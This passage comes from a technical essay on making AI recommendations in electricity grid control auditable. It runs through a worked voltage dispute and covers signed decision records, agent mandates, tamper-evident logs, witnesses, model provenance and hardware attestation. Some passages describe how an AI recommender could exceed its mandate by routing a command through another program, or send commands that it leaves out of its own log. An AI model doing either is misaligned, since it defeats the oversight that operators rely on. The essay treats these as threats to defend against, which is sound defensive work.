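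If that service confirms that the approval existed by 18:43, nobody forged it after the revocation. But the thief may still have had the card since 17:00, and an engineer who regrets an approval has a motive to report a card missing. Door logs, cameras and colleagues will help more than cryptography in settling who used the card. Between companies, a contract can make the owner of a key responsible for every signature made with it until the owner reports it lost. This decides who pays, but it doesn't establish who used the key, and the same rule would be harsh on an employee.

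Machines' signing keys need the same care. ISO/IEC calls evidence compromised if it was once satisfactory but the adjudicator no longer trusts it. The recommender signs a decision every minute, so an intruder who had its key for 30 days would compromise the evidence for 43,200 decisions. Earlier decisions remain usable if they have outside timestamps and someone can establish when the break-in began. Giving each machine its own key limits the number of decisions that one stolen key puts in doubt.

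### One record, field by field

The record below is for the illustrative 18:42 decision. The last column gives the claim that each field helps to test.

| Field | Entry | Claim it tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number and time | Decision 16,963 of the year, 18:42:00 | "There was no such decision" |
| Input values | Voltage at the feeder's far end 10.52 kV, at the substation 11.01 kV, and 38 other values; hash of all 40 | "The model had different data" |
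| Sensor source | Far-end reading from sensor 88, unsigned | "That reading came from somewhere else" |
| Model and configuration version | Model 3.2, with its hash; automatic band of ±0.1 kV | "That wasn't the version we supplied" |
| Output | 11.4 kV | "The model never recommended it" |
| Confidence | 0.58, shown to the engineer | "Nobody told us the model was unsure" |
| Rule checks | Equipment limits of 10.5 to 11.6 kV: passed. Automatic band: exceeded, approval required | "The safeguards didn't work" |
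| Machine identity | Recommender 2, with its key in the server's security chip | "Another program sent it" |
| Delegating authority | Mandate 14 from the head of network operations: up to 11.5 kV with approval, until 31 March | "The model had no authority to propose that" |
| Human approval or override | Approved unchanged at 18:42:41 with engineer 27's card at workstation 2; hash of the screen | "Nobody approved it" |
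| Command sent | 11.4 kV at 18:42:43; controller's signed receipt at 18:42:44 | "Someone changed the command on the way" |
| Measured effect | At 18:47, 11.39 kV at the substation and 256 volts at the cold store, up from 247 (limit 253) | "The voltage never rose that far" |

If the record is genuine, the supplier is wrong about the recommendation, and the manager is wrong that there was no approval. The engineer may still be right, because the record identifies only the card and the workstation. The supplier would have a better defence than its first one if other meters showed that the voltage at the far end of the feeder was really about 10.95 kilovolts, because a faulty sensor would then have caused the model to recommend 11.4. The dispute would then be about who had the card and who should have noticed the faulty sensor.

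It is better for each participant to sign its own part of the record, because a record written and signed entirely by one of the distributor's servers would be only the distributor's account of events. The recommender signs everything from the inputs to the mandate. The engineer's card signs the approval together with a hash of the recommender's part, so that nobody can attach the approval to a different recommendation. The controller signs its receipt. The distributor also needs an outside witness for the log and separate evidence of which model was running, because it runs the server.

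The distributor should store the input values as well as their hash. With the hash alone, an investigator can check whether a set of values matches the original but can't recover lost values. At two kilobytes a record, a year of decisions takes up only about a gigabyte. Storing just a hash in the record makes more sense for bulky inputs such as video, provided the original is safe elsewhere.

The confidence field needs a warning, because a score of 0.58 doesn't necessarily mean a 58% chance of being right. If a model produces no score, the field should be marked "no score produced" instead of left blank. The distributor must also record recommendations that the engineer changed or rejected. If the engineer had refused a justified increase and the voltage had dropped too low, the next claim would be about the refusal.

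### Giving the recommender an identity and limited authority

Giving an AI system its own identity, as the nine agencies advise, has benefits beyond a clearer log. If the recommender used the engineer's account, blocking the engineer's access would also stop the recommender. If it used the server's general account, a backup program on that server could send set-points under the same name.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took up this problem for AI agents, meaning systems that make decisions and act with limited human supervision. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper published in February, asked for public comments by 2 April. Their questions included:

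- What information does an agent's identity need, and should it be permanent or change with each task?
- Should the identity belong to particular hardware, software or parts of an organisation?
- How should an organisation issue, update and revoke an agent's keys?
- How can an agent prove that it has authority for a specific action, especially when it acts on someone's behalf?
- How can a log tie each action to the person who authorised it, so that nobody can deny it later?

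The paper does not answer these questions. The project it proposes would produce a practical guide, and its suggested uses are office work, security and software development, not OT. The recommender is an easier case than most of the agents NIST considers. Booth and colleagues ask how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. The recommender can only propose a voltage, so restricting its proposals to a permitted range is enough.

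Two designs published since then suggest how to record that range and who granted it. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes a signed mandate, modelled on the civil-law contract under which one person acts for another. It names the person or organisation giving the authority, the agent receiving it, the permitted actions, any conditions and the dates. Each action is automatic, needs confirmation or is forbidden. The system uses fixed rules to check actions against the mandate and refuses any that it doesn't cover, so no model helps determine its own authority. In the example, the head of network operations signs a mandate that allows automatic changes of up to 0.1 kilovolts, requires confirmation for larger ones and forbids set-points above 11.5 kilovolts.

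Racioppi's agent identity includes the model version, so a new version would presumably need a new mandate. That seems right for a model that sets voltages and rarely changes.

Authority often passes through several programs. Suppose the recommender sends its set-points to a scheduling program, which commands the controller and also serves other departments. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, points out that existing authorisation software typically records only the most recent caller. The controller's log would then show the scheduling program but not the head of network operations.

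It could also let the recommender exceed its mandate. If that mandate covers 10.8 to 11.5 kilovolts but the scheduling program may send 10.9 to 11.6, the recommender could get 11.6 past the controller by asking the program to send it. Tallam's design keeps the whole chain and allows only what every link permits, so the command would have to be between 10.9 and 11.5. Racioppi has a similar rule: a mandate can't become wider when it is passed on, and an action that needs confirmation can't become automatic.

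Neither design is ready for a substation. Tallam tested the core of the software but not a full system with live agents. The core limited authority correctly in every trial and took a few microseconds per decision. Racioppi's system is still under construction and has no measurements yet. It also refuses every action when its list of revoked mandates is too old. A business program can wait for a fresh list, but a substation always needs voltage control, so the conventional regulator would have to take over after a refusal.

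Racioppi also allows someone to approve an action afterwards by adding a signed record rather than editing the old one, which would suit decisions made in a hurry during a storm. But Racioppi acknowledges that a mandate limits an agent's authority and can't supply judgment. In the example, 11.4 kilovolts was within everyone's authority but still too high.

### Does a record need an explanation?

Such a record doesn't explain why the model chose 11.4. CISA and its partners warn that a model whose reasoning is hard to understand is also harder to correct and audit. Where the law requires a company to give reasons for a decision, a record of the decision won't be enough.

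But the three denials in the cold-store dispute are about what the model recommended, whether anyone approved it, and who used a card. Even a perfect explanation of the model's reasons would settle none of them. Without a record, the supplier could explain convincingly why its model would have chosen 11.1 that evening, and nobody could show that it had chosen 11.4.

The reasons for the decision become important if the distributor claims that the model was defective. To find them, an expert loads the same version of the model, enters the 40 values from the record and checks that it produces 11.4 again. Then the expert changes one value at a time. If replacing the faulty reading of 10.52 with 10.95 lowers the recommendation to 11.1, that reading accounts for most of the increase. This explains the one decision without anyone having to understand the whole model. It is harder to say whether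 a well-designed model should have distrusted the reading. The expert would need the supplier's test results for that, and probably a comparison with other models.

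## Building a log that cannot be changed unnoticed

In the cold-store example, the distributor keeps the record of the 18:42 decision on its own server, so the supplier can object that someone there edited or deleted records afterwards. To answer that objection, the distributor needs a tamper-evident log, which lets other people detect changes but doesn't prevent them.

### Chaining the records

The simplest log is a plain file to which the recommender adds one record a minute. Anyone who can write to the file can change 11.4 to 11.1, and a later reader has no way to tell.

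A hash chain makes each hash depend on all the earlier records:

hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁ ‖ rⱼ)

Here rⱼ is record number j, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a block of zeros.

A toy hash that anyone can check by hand shows the effect. Multiply the previous hash by 37, add ten times the set-point, and keep the last three digits. (The toy is useless for real protection.)

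| Time | Set-point when written | Hash when written | Hash if 11.4 becomes 11.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18:41 | 11.0 | 110 | 110 |
| 18:42 | 11.4 | 184 | 181 |
| 18:43 | 11.3 | 921 | 810 |

The 18:42 hash is the last three digits of 37 × 110 + 114 = 4,184, which are 184. After the edit, a reader who repeats the calculation gets 181 but finds 184 in the file. If the editor also changes 184 to 181, the mismatch moves to 18:43, where the file has 921 and the calculation gives 810. To hide the edit, the editor has to replace every later hash, and then only someone who kept a copy of the old final hash will notice.

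That one copy is enough to protect the whole log. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, proves that if two different logs end in the same hash, then at some step two different inputs to H gave the same output. Nobody knows how to find two such inputs for SHA-256.

The program that writes a log entry and the program that checks it must hash exactly the same bytes. If one writes 11.4 and the other writes 11.40, the hashes will differ and the check will raise a false alarm, so the log needs a fixed way of writing each value.

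*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes an open-source library that builds such a chain and also links each record to the earlier ones it relied on, so that a reviewer can trace a conclusion back to its sources. Adding a record took 22.42 microseconds, compared with 0.24 for an unprotected list. Checking 100,000 records took 1.21 seconds, so checking a year of the recommender's decisions would take about six seconds. Nakrani edited, reordered, deleted or inserted records in 2,000 trials, and the check caught every change. But Nakrani evidently didn't rebuild the rest of the chain after each change, and acknowledges that someone who controls the storage could do so. Rebuilding the chain for a year of decisions would take well under a minute.

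A hash chain also can't reveal that records are missing from its end. If someone deletes everything after 18:41, the remaining records still form a valid chain. *PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026), which describes a design for filtering what AI assistants see on a shared screen, acknowledges this weakness in its own hash-chained log.

### Signatures, and keys that change after every entry

If the recommender signs each entry, an intruder who reaches the storage but not the signing key can no longer rebuild the chain, but one who takes over the recommender can still sign a new history.

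Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, published a remedy in 1998. The logging machine shares a starting key, A₀, with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry, it computes a check value from the current key and the latest hash in the chain. Then it replaces the key:

Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ)

and erases the old one. Suppose an intruder takes over at 19:00. They find the 19:00 key and can compute all the later ones, but to get the 18:42 key they would have to run the hash function backwards. They can't forge a replacement for the 18:42 entry. This property is called forward security.

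The intruder can still delete the 18:42 entry, but the trusted machine will detect the deletion the next time the two machines communicate, because it can compute the key for each position from A₀. A machine that has not been compromised also writes a closing entry before it ends a log, so a log without one is suspicious. Schneier and Kelsey point out that cryptography cannot prevent deletion. Preventing it takes hardware such as a write-once disc or a printer, and they mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

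Their scheme protects the distributor against intruders, but if the trusted machine is in the distributor's head office, the distributor knows A₀ and could deceive the supplier by forging the whole log. Public-key versions avoid this because outsiders can check the log without a secret. *BAF and FI-BAF* (Yavuz, Ning and Reiter, 2012) describes one designed for devices with little computing power.

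No version helps with entries written after the break-in, since from then on the machine writes whatever the intruder wants.

### Proving that one record is in the log

If the supplier has the day's final hash and wants proof that the 18:42 record belongs to that day's chain, the distributor would have to hand over the hash just before that record and the 317 records that followed it.

A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The program hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, called the root. Each round roughly halves the number of hashes. One decision a minute gives 1,440 records a day, which take 11 rounds to reduce to the root.

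To check one record, the supplier needs only the neighbouring hash at each step. For 18:42, these are the hash of the 18:43 record, then a hash covering 18:40 and 18:41, then one covering 18:44 to 18:47, and so on. The supplier combines them in order and compares the result with the root. With 11 steps, this inclusion proof needs at most 11 hashes, or 352 bytes at 32 bytes each. For a tree covering a year, with 525,600 records, the proof needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

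When a level has an odd number of hashes, many programs pair the last one with itself, so the records a, b, c give the same root as a, b, c, c. Signing the number of records along with the root removes the ambiguity.

Trees also allow consistency proofs, which show that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged, with new ones added only at the end. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), chained timestamps go back to Haber and Stornetta, and Crosby and Wallach introduced efficient tree structures for inclusion and consistency proofs.

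### Summaries, timestamps and witnesses

None of this helps the supplier until it holds something that the distributor can't change. The distributor could send a signed summary every ten minutes, containing the number of entries, the root, the time and the hash of the previous summary. Once the supplier has the 18:50 summary, it can detect whether anyone has edited or deleted an entry that the summary covers. The distributor can still change newer entries unnoticed until it sends the next summary.

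Since the distributor signs these summaries itself, it can later make another set and backdate it. An outside timestamping service prevents this by adding the current time to each summary's hash and signing both. In the European Union, a timestamp from a "qualified" service gets a legal presumption of integrity, as Racioppi notes, so anyone who disputes the timestamp has to show that it is faulty.

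But the distributor could get timestamps at 18:50 for two versions of the log, one with 11.4 and one with 11.1, and decide in March which to show the court. It could also show one version to the supplier and the other to the regulator. This is called a split view. Both versions would pass every check described so far.

Certificate Transparency, first specified in 2013, addresses a similar problem on the web. Browsers accept website certificates from many authorities, so a bank might never learn that one of them had issued a certificate for its site to a fraudster. With Certificate Transparency, authorities put certificates in public logs built as Merkle trees, and the bank can search the logs for certificates it never requested. Log operators sign summaries of their logs, and consistency proofs let outsiders check that nothing has been removed. Outsiders still have to compare the summaries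 they receive to catch an operator who shows them different versions of a log.

A witness makes that comparison routine. The distributor sends the witness each new summary with a consistency proof. The witness checks the proof against the last summary it signed, and signs the new one only if entries have been added without changing the earlier ones. It can do this without seeing any voltage readings. The supplier would make a good witness because it has good reason to object if the distributor rewrites the log.

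Suppose the distributor, the supplier and the regulator agree on three witnesses and accept a summary only if two have signed it. Two conflicting versions would need four signatures in total, so at least one witness would have to sign both. Requiring all three signatures would be safer against dishonest witnesses, but one broken server would then delay every summary. Abak (2026) warns in *AIREP* that different keys don't prove that witnesses are independent, because one company can own several keys.

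Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested some of these steps separately in *Agent Flight Recorder* by attacking a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. The outside copy in the final column was on a blockchain.

| Attack | Plain file | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | With summaries kept outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
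| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Make a second version | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed only the change to the last event, because no later event could reveal it. The tree detected that change only because its stored hashes survived the attack. An intruder who deleted the end of both the log and the tree would go undetected unless someone had a copy on another machine.

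### Witnesses or a blockchain

A blockchain is a log that many computers maintain together, so that no single owner can rewrite it. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend publishing summaries on a public blockchain when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed in advance whom to trust. They estimate that publishing one summary costs about $6.89 on Ethereum itself and a fifth of a cent on a cheaper network built on top of it. They measured the computing work but assumed the prices, which fluctuate a lot.

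| | Three witnesses, two of which must sign | Public blockchain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust | No witness signs two versions | The blockchain stays available, and nobody can rewrite it |
| Agreement needed in advance | Who the witnesses are | Which account publishes the distributor's summaries |
| Cost of a summary every ten minutes | Probably a small server and some staff time for each witness | About $120 a year on the cheaper network, or $362,000 on Ethereum |
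| Availability | Works with one witness offline | Summaries wait if the network is down |

The second row weakens the case for a blockchain. If the distributor could secretly use two accounts, it could publish a different version from each, so everyone has to know which account is the official one. A blockchain also stores only the hash, so the parties still have to agree on who keeps the records and the proofs.

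The distributor and its supplier already have a contract, and naming three witnesses in it is simpler than using a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a timestamping service or a shared log may be the better choice when the parties have agreed on an auditor, and they didn't test their system against either. A blockchain is more useful to the cold store's owner, who never agreed to any witness, although the owner might well trust a regulator.

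In either case, the substation needs no connection to the outside. It can send its summaries one way to the business network, and a server there can pass them on.

### Events that never reach the log

If the recommender sends a command and never logs it, every hash and signature will still be correct. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 16 frameworks for AI agents and found that in all of them, only the program running the agent wrote the record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a test from that work in which researchers left events out of such records or added false ones. A hash chain over the program's own record flagged none of the 28 changes, while a second log kept outside the program flagged all of them.

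Zhao also proves that more cryptography wouldn't help. In one possible history of 12 January, an engineer approved every large voltage change. In another, the recommender also sent one large change without approval and didn't log it. The recommender's log is the same in both, so nobody can tell from that log alone which history is true. Proving that every large change had approval therefore requires a record from a second writer.

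In the example, that writer can be the substation controller, which keeps its own list of the commands it received. The distributor should check this list and the recommender's log against each other. A command with no matching decision suggests that the log is incomplete or that something else sent the command. A decision with no matching command suggests that a message was lost or that the log entry was invented. A single large command without approval disproves the claim, provided the list of approvals is complete.

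The recommender's regular schedule also makes missing records easy to notice, because it should write one every minute, or 1,440 a day, even when it changes nothing. An extra command sent between two scheduled decisions leaves no gap, so it would show up only in the controller's list.

The supplier might still object that the distributor owns the controller too. Voltage readings from the cold store's own meter would be harder to dismiss.

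### Entries that are false from the start

A log preserves false entries just as it preserves true ones. If the faulty sensor reports 10.52 kilovolts, the log records that value with a hash, a signature, a timestamp and three witnesses. An intruder who controls the recommender before 18:42 can make it sign a set-point that the model never calculated.

AIREP, Abak's protocol for recording AI decisions, reduces the problem by using four kinds of signed record for each decision. In the example, a Decision record holds the proposal of 11.4 kilovolts. Control records show that the control room sent the command and that the substation received it. An Execution record holds the controller's report that it changed the set-point, and an Effect record holds the voltage measured afterwards. Different machines can sign these records, so one machine can't easily forge a consistent set.

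The split also keeps readers from assuming that a command arrived because it was sent, or took effect because it arrived. A program compares the hash of the authorised action with the hash of the action carried out, and reports missing records as missing instead of treating them as passed.

AIREP rates records at three levels. "Core" means that the format and hashes are correct, but a forger can also produce a record that meets this level. "Authenticated" adds a signature made with a key that the person checking the record already accepts. "Witnessed" adds a recent summary signed by an independent witness, but even this level doesn't show that the record's contents are true.

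All 54 commands in the project's own release test succeeded. An outside developer then wrote a separate checking program from the published rules, and it gave the expected result in 17 of 18 cases. The developer could see the expected results while working, and Abak attributes the one mismatch to a mistake in them. No outsider has yet built both a program that writes the current version's records and one that checks them. Abak didn't measure speed or storage, so an operator can't yet tell whether AIREP would suit a small controller.

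### Waiting for a receipt, or acting first

A program can add a record to the log and lose it a moment later, because operating systems often hold new data in memory before writing it to disk. If the power fails before the data is written, the substation may have acted on a decision that left no trace. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, argues that no design can avoid the choice between replying before the record is saved and replying after. A system that replies before saving can't guarantee that the record will survive a crash.

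Beshane's prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, returns a signed receipt showing whether the record is safely on disk. Beshane rebuilt it after the released code for the first version failed to reproduce the published performance. On a laptop-class processor handling four requests at a time, the median time for a receipt was 0.14 milliseconds without waiting for the disk and 16 milliseconds with waiting. With one request at a time, a receipt took about 4 milliseconds with waiting. When waiting for the disk, the prototype handled about 240 records a second, far more than the one a minute that the recommender produces.

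The recommender should therefore wait for a receipt from its own disk before it sends an ordinary change. It shouldn't wait for the central log server or a witness, because anyone who cut the connection to either one could stop the voltage control.

A protective relay, however, should act at once and log the event afterwards. It opens a circuit breaker when, for example, a line falls to the ground, and a delay of 16 milliseconds is most of one cycle of the current on a 50-hertz grid. The relay should keep the event in memory, then write it to disk with a note that the action came first. A small backup battery can power the memory for the second or so that this takes.

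The same machine may need both rules, and it is reasonable to make an action wait only if the equipment stays safe in the meantime. Raising the voltage from 11.0 to 11.4 can wait for the disk. But at 18:47 the cold store was receiving 256 volts, above the limit of 253, and a command to lower the voltage should go ahead even if the disk is full.

RuntimeGuard-AI V2 stops completely after a failed write, so that it never leaves a gap in its numbering. Stopping would be acceptable for the recommender if the conventional voltage regulator took over, but it would be dangerous for the relay.

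The distributor can also log the decision before acting on it and the result afterwards. If a crash happens in between, the log will have a decision with no result, and the engineers will know to check the controller's list.

Beshane lists several things the receipts don't cover. Someone with full control of the machine can replace the whole log with an older valid copy, and the owner of the signing key can produce two versions. The system also accepts whatever time, user name and model name the calling program gives it.

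### Clocks

Several machines contribute to the 18:42 record, and their clocks may not match. The engineer approved the change at 18:42:41, and the controller received the command at 18:42:44. If the controller's clock is five seconds slow, its receipt shows 18:42:39, so the command seems to have arrived before anyone approved it.

Investigators of the August 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States and Canada had thousands of records with mismatched timestamps. Some simultaneous events appeared in the logs as much as seven minutes apart, according to ENR's *Unreliability continues to haunt the grid*. Modern Power Systems attributed the discrepancies to recording computers that had fallen behind and to some clocks that were not set to the national time standard. The investigators recommended synchronising all data recorders with GPS time signals.

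The investigation into the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows that reconstructing a failure takes enough instruments and good data from the companies involved, as well as accurate clocks. Digital Substation reported that there were too few phasor measurement units, which take synchronised readings many times a second, to reconstruct fully how the grid oscillated in the minutes before the blackout. According to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, the investigators also had trouble getting good data from several distributors and generating companies, and some was still missing when they wrote their factual report. In its final report (2026), ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, called for better monitoring and closer data exchange.

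For the distributor, hashes can establish the order of some events without a clock. If the command contains the hash of the approval, and the controller's receipt contains the hash of the command, then the approval came before the command and the command before the receipt, regardless of the recorded times. Hashes can also help narrow down when a record was made. A record that includes the witnesses' 18:40 signatures can't be older than those signatures, and an outside timestamp from 18:50 shows that the record existed by then.

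Hashes can't show how many seconds passed between two events, so the timestamps still depend on accurate clocks. Each machine should regularly log how far its clock is from a reference. It should also have a second time source, because GPS signals are weak and easy to jam.

### Lost connections, old controllers and old records

A substation that loses its connection should keep adding to its own chain, then send the records and a summary when the connection returns. The longer it is offline, the more records an intruder or a dishonest owner could alter unnoticed. At one decision a minute and a summary every ten minutes, about ten decisions are normally without outside protection, but after eight hours offline there are 480.

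Schneier and Kelsey advised that the machine should send its log entries to the trusted machine more often if the owner expects more frequent break-ins. They also described how to start a log without a network, by having a courier carry the start-up messages or having someone read a shortened hash over the telephone. In 1998 they thought 20 digits of the hash were enough, but more would be wise today.

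When the connection returns, machines often resend messages because they have no record of which ones arrived. If a message exactly repeats an earlier one, RuntimeGuard-AI V2 returns the original receipt without adding a second record. It rejects a message that reuses an earlier message's number with different contents.

Many old controllers can't make digital signatures, but some can compute hashes, so they could use keys that change after every entry. For the rest, a gateway in the same cabinet can sign each message as it arrives. That signature proves only what the gateway received, so the cable between the controller and the gateway needs physical protection.

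How long to keep the log depends mainly on how late someone can bring a claim. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically. According to Zhao, this requirement starts on 2 December 2027 for a group of uses that includes safety components in electricity supply. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the article doesn't require hash chains or any other cryptographic protection.

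Deleting old records can make the remaining ones impossible to check, so Tallam requires retention rules to preserve enough of the chain to check them. A year of the recommender's hashes takes up only 17 megabytes, so the distributor can keep them, along with the signed summaries, after it deletes the records. It can't restore a deleted record from its hash, but it can use the hash to verify a copy that someone else kept.

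The distributor also has to keep the public keys, the proof of who owned them, and software that can still read the format. Signature methods weaken as computers improve, so the distributor should have the old summaries timestamped again with a newer method while the old signatures are still hard to forge.

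## Proving which model produced a decision

The record of the 18:42 decision names model 3.2 and gives its hash. If an engineer had copied version 3.2 onto the server that morning but forgotten to restart the recommender, version 3.1 would still have been in memory and would have chosen the set-point. The logging program, however, would have read the version number from the new file on disk. The record would then name the wrong model, even though it would pass every hash, signature and witness check.

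The distributor in the example therefore has to show that the file labelled 3.2 is the same one the supplier built and the distributor approved, and that this file produced 11.4.

### Tracing the file from training to installation

A manifest is a signed list of files and their hashes that also records what the signer did with the files. The distributor can ask for a manifest at every step.

| Step | Who signs | What the manifest contains |
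| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Distributor's data engineer | Hash of the exported readings, dates covered, customers left out |
| Build | Supplier's training server | Hashes of the data and training code; hash of the finished weights |
| Test | Test engineer | Hashes of the weights and test cases; results |
| Approval | Head of network operations | Hashes of the weights and configuration; where the model may run, and until when |
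| Installation | Recommender's server | Hash of the file it loaded, and the time |

Anyone checking the chain follows the hashes from row to row. The hashes won't match if the supplier tested one set of weights and shipped another, or if someone converted the weights from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers after the test. That conversion is common and innocent, but it needs its own manifest, and the engineer should test the converted file.

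The configuration needs a hash because the same weights with a different automatic band lead to different actions. Abak acknowledges that an AIREP record can identify the policy behind a decision without fixing its exact version, in which case nobody can replay the rules as they stood that evening.

Three kinds of tool cover parts of this chain. Model signing puts one signature on a list of all the model's files. The signature shows that the holder of a key vouched for those exact bytes, but not how the model was made or whether anyone tested it.

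The open-source framework in-toto checks signed records of the steps that produce a model. The owner signs a layout that lists the required steps, who may perform each one, and which outputs must become which inputs. Whoever performs a step signs the hashes of the files before and after it. The check fails if someone skipped a required test or ran it on a different file. The check doesn't show whether the test was any good, and a supplier that holds all the keys can sign for steps it never took.

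A bill of materials for AI adds the base model, the datasets and the training method to the software list that the nine agencies recommend. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have fields for these. If someone finds a flaw in a base model, the distributor can look up within minutes whether its recommender uses that model. But the supplier writes the list and may leave things out, and the list isn't evidence about any particular decision.

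The link between the data and the weights is the weakest in the chain. Nobody can calculate the hash of the weights from the hash of the data, and repeating the training rarely gives identical weights, so the distributor has to trust the supplier's build manifest. Cryptographic proofs of training exist but are slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that one system takes two to four minutes to prove a single fine-tuning step on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. The distributor would do better to have the supplier run the build on the distributor's own server.

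### Running the decision again

The simplest check is to re-run the stored model on the stored inputs. This can fail even when everyone is honest.

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 disappears in the rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A neural network adds up thousands of products, and a graphics chip splits those sums into pieces that it calculates in parallel. How it splits them depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of requests the chip is handling together (the batch size).

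*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) recounts that in September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced most of the variation in language models' answers, with random word choice switched off, to changing batch sizes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but that users don't control which batch their request joins.

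Engineers have found several remedies. Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted calculations that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, according to *LLM-42* (2026). *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a resulting drop of up to 52% in the number of requests SGLang serves per second. *LLM-42* instead generates text the fast way, checks it against a repeatable calculation, and goes back if the two differ. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the batch size and layout, which gives identical results with standard software.

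Running the same calculation on a different chip can also change the result. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran seven test calculations on three generations of NVIDIA chips. Their method, which fixes the order of every addition, gave identical results on all three generations for all seven calculations, while the best earlier method did so for none. This covers the layers that do most of the arithmetic in a language model, but not every part of it.

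The recommender is an easier case because it makes one decision at a time. The distributor can fix the software version and the number of parallel threads, and keep a spare server with the same processor. It can also use a model that calculates in whole numbers, whose sums are exact in any order. Even then, *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that two programs can each be repeatable and still give different results. They may round differently when they scale the sums back down, so the paper allows only scale factors that are powers of two.

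If exact agreement is impossible, the expert needs a tolerance. With the earlier method, Cooper and colleagues found differences between chips of at most about five parts in a million. An error of that size would move a final answer of 11.4 kilovolts by about 0.06 volts. Because the recommender rounds to the nearest 100 volts, even this small error could change the set-point if the unrounded answer is close to a rounding boundary. If the unrounded answers are spread evenly, about 590 a year are that close. The record should therefore include the unrounded answer, which the expert can compare within, say, one volt.

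A tolerance also allows the wrong model to match if it is similar enough. Suppose 3.1 and 3.2 agree to within a volt on half of all decisions. One match is then weak evidence of which model ran. If the decisions are independent, the wrong model would match twenty in a row only about once in a million times. The expert should therefore pick decisions from different days and kinds of weather, to make them more nearly independent.

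The re-run needs every input, including those that are easy to overlook. Cooper and colleagues tested one model that automatically adds the current date to its instructions. When their tests ran past midnight, the change of date alone caused up to 37.6% of the prompts to give different answers on different chips. A re-run in March would have the same problem if a voltage model took the day of the week from the server's clock.

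### Asking the hardware what it loaded

A re-run shows what the stored model would have done, while attestation gives evidence of what was on the server at the time. The supplier can check the recommender's server through the following exchange.

1. The supplier sends the server a fresh random number.
2. The server looks up its measurements. At start-up, each piece of software hashed the next piece before running it, and the last piece hashed the model and configuration before loading them. The server's security chip, a TPM, added each hash to a running value, as in a hash chain, so nobody can remove one without restarting the server.
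3. The chip signs the running values together with the random number, using a key that never leaves the chip.
4. The supplier checks the signature and the number, then compares the values with those for the approved software and model 3.2.

The random number stops the server from replaying last week's answer. The exchange would also reveal the forgotten restart, because the chip would hold the hash of 3.1, the file the server actually loaded.

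A signature shows what the server calculated only if it covers the input and output of that particular run, which researchers call proof of execution. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind built on a small Arm microcontroller with a simple trusted execution environment. The protected code reads the sensor, runs the model without interruption, and signs the result together with the identities of the program and model. If anything stops the run early, the code doesn't produce a signature.

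On a 76-kilobyte image classifier, the protection added 0.83 milliseconds to a run of about 1,161 milliseconds, and signing took another 230 milliseconds. The recommender could easily run this way once a minute, but a controller with urgent tasks couldn't have its other work blocked for more than a second. Kiri and colleagues don't consider physical attacks, and they trust the company that provides the model. In the cold-store dispute that company is the supplier, so the distributor also has to approve the program and the model's hash.

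Vinjam and Narukulla (2025), in *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, propose a certificate for each answer from a language model on a local computer. It contains the time, hashes of the question and answer, the hash of the model's manifest, the device's identity, the precision of the weights and the software version. The TPM signs this record along with its measurements, and the computer adds the certificate to a hash chain. An outsider then checks five things:

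- that the TPM's certificate leads back to its manufacturer
- that the signature is valid
- that the measurements match approved software
- that the manifest's hash matches the one the model's developer published
- that the hash of the disputed answer matches the certificate

Vinjam and Narukulla specify the certificates but report no working version or timings, so the 230 milliseconds from *VECODI* is only a rough guide to how long one might take on different hardware.

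The distributor would also need to fill two gaps in the design. First, the certificate includes no challenge from an outsider, so its age depends on the computer's own clock. Including the witnesses' latest signature would limit that age, as it does for log records. Second, the TPM signs whatever record the ordinary software gives it. If an intruder takes over that software after start-up, the measurements stay correct and the TPM will sign a certificate for an answer the model never gave. The software should at least measure the model file into the TPM when loading it, instead of only writing the file's hash into the record.

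As with TEEs, someone with the right equipment and access to the machine may be able to defeat the hardware or steal its keys.

### Proving the calculation without showing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof of inference shows that a particular model turns a particular input into a particular output, without revealing the weights. The supplier first publishes a commitment to the weights. Like a hash, the commitment fixes the weights, but it also lets the supplier prove facts about them later. A sound system prevents anyone from producing an acceptable proof for an output that the committed model wouldn't give, as *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) sets out. The architecture is usually public, and in the standard arrangement the checker sees the input and output.

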